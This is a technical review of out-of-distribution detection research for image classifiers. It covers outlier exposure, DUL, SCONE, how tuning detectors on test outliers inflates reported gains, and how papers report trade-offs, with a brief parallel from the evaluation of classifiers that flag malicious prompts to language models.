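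If d is large, the theorem's bound is weak. A flexible network might be able to treat outliers and noisy images of dogs quite differently, and then the bound allows a low loss on both. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that outliers are so diverse that some will always resemble altered ID images, which seems reasonable for near-OOD data but less so for handwritten digits. The bound also applies to the loss, not accuracy. A network that gives "dog" 11% and each of nine other classes about 9.9% has a high loss but still picks the right label. The theorem therefore explains why confidence should fall, but the evidence that accuracy also falls comes from the experiments.

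The theorem covers detectors based on MSP. The paper's argument for the energy version of OE is less formal. Training lowers an outlier's logits in proportion to their softmax probabilities, so the largest logit falls fastest and the probabilities again end up nearly equal.

### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL), which marks an input as foreign without changing its class probabilities. The network's outputs become the parameters α₁, …, α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all K parameters. The sum controls how tightly the distribution clusters around that prediction.

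With three classes, for example, the parameters (90, 5, 5) and (18, 1, 1) both give probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The second distribution is more spread out, with a differential entropy of −4.0 compared with −4.9. DUL uses this spread, called distributional uncertainty, as its OOD score. A noisy image of a dog and an outlier can therefore have equally confident predictions but very different OOD scores.

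DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier with a three-term loss. The first term is the usual classification loss on ID images. The second penalises the network unless the spread on a sample outlier grows by a set margin. The third penalises any change in the outlier's class probabilities, which is meant to stop the uncertainty from affecting altered images.

On CIFAR-10, DUL keeps all its accuracy on noisy images and lowers FPR95 from 41.96% to 5.89%. The energy version of OE detects slightly better, with an FPR95 of 3.61%. Adding DUL's third term to that version raised its accuracy on noisy images from 79.03% to 87.45%, but also raised FPR95 to 6.17%. Adding the term to OE itself restored accuracy but raised FPR95 from 6.63% to 29.56%. This fits the theory, since OE depends on changing the class probabilities, which the added term prevents.

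The results are good, but the CIFAR tests are easy. All six outlier sets consist of scenes, textures or house numbers, and one is the resized LSUN collection that OpenOOD excludes because of its image artefacts. The theorem implies that the conflict should be worst for outliers that resemble ID images, and these tests contain hardly any such outliers.

The ImageNet-200 test does include NINCO and SSB-hard, and it shows almost no conflict between detection and accuracy on noisy images. That accuracy is 74.84% with ordinary training, 74.75% with OE and 75.59% with DUL. However, OE improves detection very little on this benchmark. DUL has the lowest FPR95, at 49.14%, but using the largest logit of an ordinary network gives 51.62% without any sample outliers.

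### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) train a system on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment, which are a mixture of ordinary images, altered images of known classes and real outliers. An earlier method, WOODS, also learns from unlabelled data. It is designed to push the energy of as many deployment inputs as possible above zero, where the system flags them, but it must keep at least 95% of the ordinary training images below zero and classify them well.

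WOODS pushes the scores of the noisy dog images above zero along with those of the outliers. In the main test, half of the deployment data were CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and a tenth were images of house numbers. WOODS classified only 52.76% of noisy test images correctly, compared with 75.05% for an ordinary network. OE did worse, at 37.61%, because it treated the whole mixture as outliers and so learned to make uncertain predictions on noisy images of known classes.

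Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, adds a margin by requiring ordinary training images to have an energy below some negative value η, rather than just below zero. To meet this requirement, the network has to raise the logits of the correct classes, which also benefits nearby altered images.

They prove this for a simplified two-class network with logits g/2 and −g/2, where the sign of g decides the class. An energy below η forces |g| to be greater than 2(−η − log 2). Now suppose that each altered image lies within a distance δ of an ordinary image of the same class in feature space, and that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving from the ordinary image to the altered one then changes g by at most Lδ. This is too little to reverse the sign if

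η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

With L = 4 and δ = 1, for example, a margin of −2.7 is enough. But the proof does not cover outliers. In this simplified network the energy is never higher than −log 2, so a detector with its threshold at zero would accept every input.

In the experiments, the margin trades detection for accuracy:

| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy (%) | Accuracy, clean (%) | FPR95 on house numbers (%) |
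|---|---|---|---|
| None (WOODS) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 |

A margin of −10 raises accuracy on noisy images by 32 points but lets through five times as many outliers. A margin of −20 nearly doubles the number of outliers again without improving accuracy. At −10, SCONE still beats the ordinary network on both accuracy on noisy images and outlier detection; the energy score on that network had an FPR95 of 35.59%. The trade-off is similar on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy on noisy images rises from 44.46% with WOODS to 65.34% with SCONE, and FPR95 rises from 10.50% to 27.13%.

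These gains depend on the deployment mixture, which contained the same type of noise and the same collection of outliers as the test. When Bai and colleagues left the noisy images out of the mixture, SCONE's accuracy was 76.52%, almost the same as WOODS's (76.44%) and little better than ordinary training. This dependence probably explains why SCONE did badly in the comparison by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, where the sample outliers were ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on noisy images there was 78.80%, more than eight points below ordinary training.

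Conditions also change after deployment. For example, a car might collect its data in fog and then drive in snow. The original experiments used fixed mixtures, so they did not cover shifts that develop over time. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the method to these shifts.

### Should a detector flag covariate shift at all?

This comparison assumes that accepting the blurred dog is correct, but researchers still disagree about that. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the OpenOOD rule, arguing that the classifier should be able to handle altered images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as OOD data, so its detector is rewarded for flagging drawings that it should accept under the OpenOOD rule. For the same images, a higher AUROC can therefore mean better flagging in one paper and better acceptance in another.

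Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting familiar objects in changed conditions. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new, and users who ignore flagged answers lose the benefit of a classifier that copes well with blur. Li and colleagues add that researchers deliberately design networks and augmentation to keep predictions the same under such changes, so it makes little sense to use those predictions to detect the changes. They advise deciding beforehand whether a system should generalise to altered inputs or detect them.

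The case for flagging altered images is that the classifier is less reliable on them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes this view and tests how well OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors catch covariate shift, using settings tuned on new classes. The ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels roughly two thirds of the altered images in the full-spectrum test, which gives the argument some support. A hospital might also want to know that a scanner has started producing blurred images, even if the diagnoses are still correct.

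A compromise is to flag an image only when the classifier's answer is wrong, whatever the cause. *ImageNet-OOD* calls this failure detection and finds that, of nine detectors, MSP does this best in every comparison. With ImageNet-R as the known-class images, MSP's AUROC is 76.1%, compared with 66.4% for energy and 67.1% for ViM.

Even on ordinary photographs, which method is better can depend on which of the two goals is used. The largest logit is 0.7 points better than MSP at finding new classes but 2.8 points worse at finding failures. It ranks the new classes almost exactly as MSP does, but it gives higher scores to ID images that the network has misclassified. This helps if every ID image should be accepted, but hurts if the user wants to catch mistakes. Neither goal covers the hospital's scanner, because failure detection should not flag images that are diagnosed correctly. A separate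 check of image quality would probably work better there than an OOD score.

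## How much of a reported gain survives on a test set the detector was not tuned on?

Tuning one constant on realistic sample outliers usually changes a detector's results very little. Fitting a flexible score on them appears to gain much more, but most of that gain disappears when the test outliers come from a dataset not used for fitting. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score then does worse than an unfitted one.

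Unlike outlier exposure, the methods below leave the classifier unchanged and use outliers only to decide how to compute the score.

### How OOD data enters a detector before the test

The simplest way to tune a detector is to choose a constant. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and alters each image slightly, which tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used an OOD dataset to choose the temperature, the size of the alteration and the threshold. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the 2017 paper tried 21 alteration sizes on an equal mixture of ID and OOD validation images and repeated the search for every OOD dataset, so in effect each test set had its own version of the detector.

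A second way is to learn weights for a network's layers. The fuller detector of Lee and colleagues takes a weighted sum of the layers' Mahalanobis scores, Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). According to *Igeood* (2022), the weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression trained on a mixture of ID and OOD examples to predict 1 for ID and 0 for OOD.

Researchers can also combine different scores. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) starts from the distance to the nearest class mean and adds a term, weighted by a constant α, for how much the distances to all the class means vary. A photograph of a dog should lie close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot. An outlier tends to be far from every class mean, so its distances vary less. Larger combinations use a dozen or more scores, each with its own weight.

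A detector can have many possible settings. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the medical imaging benchmark, searches 11 values of k for nearest-neighbour distance and 70 combinations of two constants for GEN, an entropy score. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tries between 210 and 695 settings of nearest-neighbour distance per network and reports the best one separately for each type of image artefact. This shows each method at its best, but a user who doesn't know which artefact to expect couldn't choose settings this way.

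Researchers usually test a fitted score on images held out from the fitting, which rules out memorising individual images. But if those images come from the same OOD dataset, the test cannot show whether the score detects novelty in general or only images from that dataset. Suppose a researcher fits a score on half of a set of texture photographs and tests it on the other half. The photographs are all close-ups, and many may look a bit like honeycomb, which is an ImageNet class. A score that learned to flag close-ups or honeycomb would do very well on the second half but might still accept an unfamiliar animal as in-distribution.

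### An early warning

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested this by using three datasets at a time: the ID dataset, one that supplied outliers for fitting, and another that supplied outliers for the test. They used all compatible combinations of collections ranging from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, which made 308 experiments per method, compared with 46 in the usual two-dataset evaluation.

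An ordinary binary classifier trained to separate ID images from the first set of outliers was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets. On the third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to fit the first outliers, the more its accuracy on them overstated its accuracy on the third dataset. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

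These figures probably exaggerate how badly the scores rank outliers. Each method's threshold also came from the first set of outliers, and a misplaced threshold lowers accuracy even if the ranking is good. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Fitting on a single outlier dataset is also a harsh condition, since a practitioner could collect several.

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) notes that most methods at the time tuned their hyperparameters on samples from the same OOD dataset used for testing, which it calls one-vs-one evaluation.

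### Measuring the inflation

Lee and Kang measured how much of a reported gain depends on having fitted the score on the test dataset. They split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fitted the same kind of score in two ways:

- In the within protocol, they fitted it on A and t_a. Its AUROC on B and t_b is w(t).
- In the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. Its AUROC, again on B and t_b, is h(t).

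The inflation is the difference, averaged over the OOD datasets:

I = average over t of [ w(t) − h(t) ]

Suppose a score reaches 95% on textures after fitting on other textures, and 88% after fitting on every OOD dataset except textures. Its inflation on textures is 7 points. Both cases use the same test images and the same ID images for fitting, so the difference comes from the outliers used for fitting.

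To judge whether fitting helps at all, they needed a good score with nothing to fit. They built one, called VarRatio, from the two quantities that Kim and Yoon use. If d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed from feature vectors of length one, then

VarRatio(x) = log min_c d_c − log Var_c(d_c)

A higher score means a more foreign input. An ID image with distances of 1, 10 and 10 has a variance of 18 and a score of −2.9. An outlier with distances of 6, 9 and 9 has a variance of 2 and a score of 1.1. VarRatio is a strong baseline because it had a higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks.

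The ImageNet-1K tests used 11 publicly available networks, including ResNets and transformers, and the five OpenOOD test sets. For CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang trained six architectures three times each and used six test sets. They then fitted increasingly flexible scores. The smallest had a single fitted constant, α, which they also chose on OpenOOD's designated validation set. The middle ones combined up to 13 summary quantities, such as the nearest distance, the energy and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest used the whole feature vector. The linear fits were ridge discriminants (linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights), and the others were small neural networks. The table gives AUROC (%).

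| What was fitted | ImageNet-1K, reported | ImageNet-1K, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the designated validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, on the test dataset itself | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 quantities, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
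| 13 quantities, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet-1K, the linear fit on all features appears to gain 9.8 points over VarRatio, but the gain is 2.5 points on a test set it was not tuned on. On CIFAR-100, it appears to gain 13.7 points but scores 6.1 points below VarRatio on such a test set.

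The difference is clearer at the usual threshold. The linear fit on all features has a reported FPR95 of 5.0% on ImageNet-1K, but 35.3% on datasets left out of the fitting, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 rises from the reported 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

Fitting still helped on ImageNet-1K, where the linear fit on all features beat VarRatio on each of the 11 networks, even on held-out datasets. One reason may be that the ImageNet test sets are all ordinary photographs, so a fit to four of them is also useful on the fifth. The CIFAR-100 test sets have less in common, ranging from objects to handwritten digits.

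The inflation also varied across the ImageNet test sets. For the linear fit on all features, it was 15.1 points on SSB-hard and 7.6 on NINCO, the two near-OOD sets. On the far sets, it was 7.0 on Textures, 3.8 on iNaturalist and 2.8 on OpenImage-O. Scores on the far sets had less room to fall, because the reported scores were close to 100% and held-out scores on easy outliers also tend to be high. Still, a paper that reported only the fitted figures would mislead readers most about near-OOD detection.

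### Is it safe to tune one constant?

Lee and Kang conclude that choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset is sound. When they chose it on the other test sets instead, no ImageNet network's result changed by more than 0.28 points. On CIFAR-100 the average change was also close to zero, though changes for individual architectures ranged from −1.2 to 0.5.

As they acknowledge, this comparison has a small flaw, because OpenOOD's validation outliers share a source with one of the test sets. The constant is therefore tuned on the test dataset in one case out of five or six. That should, if anything, make inflation more likely, so it is fairly reassuring that they found none.

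The constant also had little effect. It improved on VarRatio by about 0.3 points on ImageNet-1K and was 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100. Tuning a constant with so little effect can't inflate a reported gain by much, so the result may not apply to constants that matter more, such as the percentile at which ReAct clips activations.

A constant that works on one network may fail on another. For two ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe, the best values of α on OpenImage-O were 0.076 and 0.0073. They differ because the best α depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature multiplies the squared distances by 4 and their variance by 16, so α has to shrink to keep the two terms in balance. VarRatio avoids this problem because doubling the features lowers every input's score by log 4, which doesn't change the ranking. When Lee and Kang rescaled the published α for each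 network, they found that the score beat Mahalanobis++ on all 11 ImageNet networks but averaged 0.05 points less than VarRatio.

### What does the fit learn?

Ordinary overfitting does not explain the results well. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 quantities and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation on ImageNet-1K rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points. The held-out AUROC hardly changed, falling from 90.15% to 89.81%.

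They suspected that the fit learns which classes a particular OOD dataset resembles. To test this, they ran the same kind of linear fit on two versions of the same data. The unsorted version lists the distance from an image to every class in a fixed order, so the fit can learn that images close to "honeycomb" are probably outliers. The sorted version lists the same distances in order of size, so the fit can use the smallest distance but not the identity of the class it belongs to. Both versions also include the squared length of the feature vector after rescaling by the covariance.

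On ImageNet-1K, the inflation was 8.3 points for the unsorted version and 3.1 for the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 points for the unsorted version and 6.8 for the sorted one. The unsorted version had more inflation on all 17 networks, although the two versions contain the same numbers.

A second control compared the 13 summary quantities, which also hide the identity of the classes, with 13 random directions in feature space, which do not. Both had the same number of parameters. The random directions inflated by 10.9 points on ImageNet-1K, compared with 1.9 for the summary quantities, and by 20.4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.8. The random directions were a poor detector, with a held-out AUROC of only 58.4% on ImageNet-1K, but a better detector can also inflate more. The unsorted distances at full width detected held-out ImageNet outliers better than the sorted ones cut down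 to 13 directions, and they still inflated 3.7 times as much.

The controls show that class identity causes most of the extra inflation, but it may still be useful for detection. On held-out datasets, the full unsorted version was slightly better than the sorted one for ImageNet-1K (90.1% against 88.9%) but worse for CIFAR-100 (76.1% against 80.0%). The ImageNet-1K order reversed when Lee and Kang used a fixed ridge penalty instead of choosing it on part of the fitting data, so neither version is clearly better on ImageNet-1K.

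### A length times an angle

For a linear score, a short derivation shows where the inflation comes from. Let Δ_t be the difference between the average outlier in dataset t and the average ID input, and assume that both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ. A score wᵀx separates the two averages by wᵀΔ_t. Its standard deviation within each group is √(wᵀΣw), so the separation in standard deviations is

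d′ = wᵀΔ_t / √(wᵀΣw)

The within protocol fits the score on dataset t. The best weights are then w = Σ⁻¹Δ_t, and substituting them gives

d′ = √(Δ_tᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_t) = ‖Δ_t‖

This is the Mahalanobis length of the displacement Δ_t. The hold-out protocol uses the average displacement of the other datasets, Δ̄, so the weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δ̄. Substituting these gives

d′ = Δ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ_t / ‖Δ̄‖ = ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t

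where θ_t is the angle between Δ_t and Δ̄, measured in the same way as the lengths. The gap between the two protocols is therefore

‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). In the earlier one-dimensional example, which is an extreme case, the score is fitted on outliers at −2 and tested on outliers at 2, so the length is 2 and the cosine is −1. The gap is 4, so d′ falls from 2 to −2 and AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.079.

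The averages for the two 13-parameter fits on ImageNet-1K show how the length and the angle combine:

| What the linear score uses | Length | Cosine | Length × (1 − cosine) | Measured gap in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 summary quantities | 1.61 | 0.891 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 random feature directions | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

When the score is fitted on the test dataset, the summary quantities separate outliers from ID images almost three times as well as the random directions do. The summary quantities lose only about a tenth of their separation when that dataset is held out, while the random directions lose about 60%. The formula predicts that AUROC falls from 87% to 84% for the summary quantities and from 65% to 56% for the random directions. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying two averages rather than averaging the products.

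The angle is small for the summary quantities because they ignore which class an outlier resembles. If texture photographs lie near "honeycomb" and unfamiliar plants lie near "daisy", a score that uses class identity needs a different direction for each. If both lie at a similar distance from their nearest class, the summary quantities shift in the same direction for both. Using more feature directions mainly increases the length. With random directions, the average length grew from 0.16 for two directions to 3.55 for all directions, while the cosine rose only from 0.41 to 0.49.

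Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973. Lee and Kang point out that the prediction needs only the data used for fitting, so a practitioner can compute it without running the hold-out test. Finding Δ_t still requires examples from dataset t, so the prediction can show which available datasets would be hard to detect if left out, but not how well the score will work on outliers that nobody has collected.

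### How far do these results reach?

Lee and Kang list several limits. They tested only ridge discriminants and one kind of neural network, on two benchmarks. The formula assumes a linear score and equal covariance, so it applies to the neural networks only by analogy. The measured gap ranged from about three quarters to five thirds of the predicted one, and tended to fall short for the widest fits. They also could not retrain the ImageNet networks to see how much the results vary between training runs.

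The inflation also shrinks as more datasets are used for fitting. For the unsorted distances on ImageNet-1K, it fell from 13.7 points with one fitting dataset to 8.3 with four. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 25.9 with one to 16.8 with five. It was still falling in both cases, so a practitioner with twenty varied collections of outliers might keep much more of the gain, but the benchmarks are too small to test this. A few more datasets of the same kind are unlikely to solve the problem, because the average angle between the unsorted fits and the held-out displacements narrowed only slowly.

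### Tuning without any outliers

Another option is to tune a detector on ID data alone. *Generalized ODIN* does this for the size of the image alteration, choosing the size that most raises the scores of ID validation images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, propose a more general method. To show why it might be needed, they first tuned several leading detectors on different OpenOOD datasets. The same detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning dataset that the ranking of detectors sometimes changed.

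Their method makes its own outliers from the training classes. For CIFAR-10, it might leave out cats and trucks, train a new network on the other eight classes, and treat the cats and trucks as OOD. The steps are:

1. Leave out M randomly chosen classes and train a network on the rest. Repeat this with different random choices.
2. Search for the detector settings that give the best average AUROC over all these networks, with the left-out classes as outliers.
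3. Repeat the search for several values of M and keep the value whose settings do best on newly drawn samples.
4. Use those settings on the original network, which has learned every class.

Averaging in the second step is meant to stop the settings from depending on one lucky or unlucky choice of classes. For CIFAR-10, this requires 50 extra networks, ten for each M from 1 to 5.

Mondal and colleagues compared this method with tuning on random noise and on ID images altered to fool the classifier. They used three detectors with one constant each (ReAct, ASH and nearest-neighbour distance), one with three constants (VRA) and one with seven (PLF). VRA and PLF reshape activations more flexibly than ReAct. The new method helped most with PLF, for which it gave the best AUROC on 10 of 12 CIFAR tests, all five ImageNet-200 tests and three of the five ImageNet-1K tests with a ResNet-50. The results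 were mixed for the detectors with one constant.

Tuning even one constant on unrealistic data can seriously harm detection. On that ResNet-50, choosing k for nearest-neighbour distance on random noise gave an AUROC of 63.8% on iNaturalist, compared with 86.0% when k was chosen on left-out classes. Lee and Kang found that tuning one constant was safe, but this probably depends on having validation outliers that somewhat resemble real ones.

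The more demanding comparison is with OpenOOD's validation outliers. The table shows near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC (%) on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | Constants | Tuned on OpenOOD's validation outliers | Tuned on left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 77.44 / 92.64 |
| ASH | 1 | 78.17 / 95.74 | 78.22 / 95.26 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 71.48 / 89.93 |
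| VRA | 3 | 77.75 / 94.89 | 75.29 / 91.85 |
| PLF | 7 | 76.82 / 95.27 | 78.08 / 91.90 |

Mondal and colleagues call the two ways of tuning generally comparable. That is fair for the detectors with one constant, but VRA and PLF each lose more than three points on the far sets. Across the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on left-out classes lowered far-OOD AUROC in all ten comparisons and raised near-OOD AUROC in eight. This is expected, because a left-out class of the training set is a near outlier. Part of the far-OOD difference may arise because OpenOOD's tuning uses validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also a far test set.

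On ImageNet-200, for ASH, nearest-neighbour distance and PLF, the third step led to the choice of left-out class count with the lowest average AUROC on the real test sets, although the differences were under one point. Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. They warn that training so many extra networks would take a lot of computation for large language models or for tasks such as labelling every pixel in an image.

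Lee and Kang tried using left-out classes as outliers to choose α on CIFAR-100. The resulting detector did not match VarRatio, and the chosen α varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes were left out. Averaging over many choices of classes should reduce that variation, but the detector might still fall short of VarRatio, since left-out classes may be the wrong kind of outlier for choosing α. Lee and Kang leave open whether any substitute made from ID data would work.

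### A parallel from text

The same problem appears in classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. These are trained on both malicious and harmless prompts, so they are not OOD detectors in the usual sense, but researchers evaluate them on similar collections of datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations.

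Fomin measured an AUC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset in both the training and test portions. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. The AUC over all these tests was 0.912. On three other language models, the gap between the two evaluations ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One cause is that many of the datasets contained only one class. Of the 17 left after merging two similar ones, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the answer right. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy, and from a sparser representation of them with 96.6%. Single-class datasets cannot be the whole explanation, because on five datasets with a real mixture of the two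 classes, the gap in accuracy was 12.5 points, larger than the overall gap in AUC.

The overall AUC of 0.912 may be slightly too low. It pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and if one scores all prompts higher than the others do, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of one type of attack, which makes the test harder than a change of source alone.

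The losses on individual datasets were hard to predict. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on one of the six datasets with official test sets and by 25.4 points on another. Results also depended on the language model. On one held-out dataset of malicious prompts, the classifier caught 98.9% of the prompts with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B.

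## How do papers report trade-offs, and what do their tables leave out?

A trade-off between hard and easy test sets often appears in a paper's detailed tables but not in the average quoted in its abstract. Other trade-offs are missing even from the tables, because the researchers did not measure ID accuracy, try a second backbone or repeat the training.

### What an average assumes

Suppose researchers test two detectors on two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets. Detector A has an AUROC of 85% on all five, while detector B has 70% on each near set and 95% on each far set. Both average 85%, but for a user whose outliers all resemble the near sets, B wrongly ranks 30% of pairs of an outlier and an in-distribution input, compared with 15% for A.

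The AUROC on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the AUROCs on its parts, so choosing an average means guessing how often a user will meet each kind of outlier. The plain mean over these five sets gives near outliers a weight of 40%. Averaging within each group and then across the two groups raises that weight to 50% and lowers B's score to 82.5%.

Lee and Kang average over datasets and note that averaging by group first would change their CIFAR-100 results by more than one point, which is enough to reverse a ranking. For example, on CIFAR-100, ViM averages 79.46% over the six OpenOOD test sets and MSP averages 78.60%. If the near and far groups count equally, ViM drops to 78.34% and MSP rises to 79.02%.

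An average over several benchmarks can hide a method's losses on some of them. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the version of FOLD combined with ReAct leads ASH by 4.1 points on average over four benchmarks. Nearly all of that lead comes from CIFAR-10, where ASH does very badly and trails by 14.9 points. ASH is slightly better on both ImageNet benchmarks.

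### How papers word a loss

The same paper, from June 2026, is a useful example because it reports results for every test set. According to the abstract, FOLD improves average AUROC by 1.63 points and FPR95 by 2.30 points over earlier methods. Both figures are for FOLD combined with ReAct, and the baseline is ReAct for AUROC but ViM for FPR95. FOLD by itself gains 0.92 points of AUROC over ReAct and ties with ViM on FPR95.

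The FOLD paper acknowledges in an appendix that its method isn't the best on every test set, but describes its average performance as "competitive and stable". With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, all three versions of FOLD do slightly worse than MSP (77.1% to 78.1%, against 78.5%). With house numbers as outliers, they beat MSP by 7 to 9 points. The small loss matters more than its size suggests because both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of web images, so a detector gets little help from differences in how the pictures look.

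Papers can also call results "comparable" when the loss is large. AutoFOLD chooses FOLD's one constant without any outliers, and the paper calls its performance comparable to that of the version tuned on validation outliers. This is accurate for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, the two benchmarks in the paper's plot of sensitivity to the constant. But with a CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 as outliers, AUROC falls from 78.05% to 70.96%. On ImageNet-1K, the average for the version with ReAct falls from 88.04% to 83.85%. Mondal and colleagues also called their two ways of tuning comparable, despite the far-OOD losses of VRA and PLF.

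The detailed tables also show good results that the averages hide. FOLD with ReAct beats ReAct alone on 18 of the 22 combinations of ID dataset and test set, and is at most 1.2 points worse on the other four. An abstract could report the number of wins and the largest drop in one sentence, and I would find them more useful than the average when choosing a detector.

Two other papers from 2026 report losses more directly. Lee and Kang state that none of their fitted scores beat the unfitted one on every CIFAR-100 architecture. Balachandran reports that a detector based on switching off parts of a network did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance in ten of twelve settings. Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim that the gap between supervised and unsupervised detection grows as outliers get closer to the ID data. The supporting correlation was −0.79, but the measure of closeness was itself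 a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation was −0.035. Neither paper is mainly meant to promote a new detector, which probably makes it easier to be frank. These papers are too few to show which style is more common.

### What papers leave out

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the ID and OOD datasets used in more than 100 recent papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern. Several papers used test sets with known problems, and the inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD was released. Most test sets in the literature would count as far-OOD in their benchmark, so researchers can follow common practice without ever testing the harder case. The survey covers only the choice of datasets, not how many papers use one backbone, train once or omit ID accuracy.

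Even OpenOOD v1.5 has gaps in its accuracy results. It reports no ID accuracy for CIDER on any of the four benchmarks, or for NPOS on the three where Zhang and colleagues ran it. Both methods train a network without a final classification layer, and their official code does not include the exact procedure for measuring accuracy. NPOS has the highest far-OOD AUROC in the main ImageNet-200 results, but readers cannot tell whether it also lowered accuracy. Training a linear classifier on the frozen features, as Zhang and colleagues did for DINOv2, could fill these gaps.

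Changing the backbone can change which version of a method looks best. On the ResNets used for FOLD's main results, the version with ReAct has the highest average. On a RegNet, that version reaches 89.39%, behind plain FOLD (93.78%) and six of the eleven older detectors, including energy (92.82%). The paper usefully tests four extra architectures, although all are convolutional. Krumpl and colleagues found differences among 56 versions of one ResNet-50, which suggests that even a single architecture needs to be tested with more than one training recipe.

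Repeated training runs show which differences are too small to trust. The first version of OpenOOD used one run per method, and OpenOOD v1.5 uses three, except on ImageNet-1K. On the far sets of CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs is 2.6 points for ASH but only 0.1 for nearest-neighbour distance. FOLD's results for CIFAR and ImageNet-200 are also averages over three runs, but the paper reports the spread only for its curvature measurements and not for AUROC. This makes FOLD's lead of 0.27 points over nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 hard to judge. Two post-hoc detectors are usually applied to the same trained networks, so a lucky run may help both, and the most useful figure would be the spread of the difference between their scores.

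Papers also often leave out how much time and memory a detector needs. Zhang and colleagues, who know of very few papers that consider either, timed detectors on 200 ImageNet images. They found that some, including nearest-neighbour distance and ASH, can take orders of magnitude longer than simple ones such as MSP. Running time may depend heavily on the implementation, because the FOLD paper reports that all its versions, including the one that uses ASH's pruning, take about as long as an ordinary forward pass.

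### Are the outliers really outliers?

As Balachandran recounts, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet contain objects from ID classes. In some sets, more than half of the images contain such objects. They built NINCO as a hand-checked replacement.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the damage. Let c be the share of "outliers" that actually show ID objects, and let F be the detector's FPR95 on the real outliers. If the mislabelled images score like ordinary ID images, the detector correctly accepts 95% of them, and each one counts as an error:

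measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · F + 0.95 · c

With F = 10% and c = 20%, the measured rate is 27%. The same contamination would lower an AUROC of 95% to 86% and one of 85% to 78%, so it also shrinks the gap between a good detector and a mediocre one. It can even reverse their ranking if the mislabelled images are unusual examples of their class, because a detector that wrongly flags them as out-of-distribution is scored as correct.

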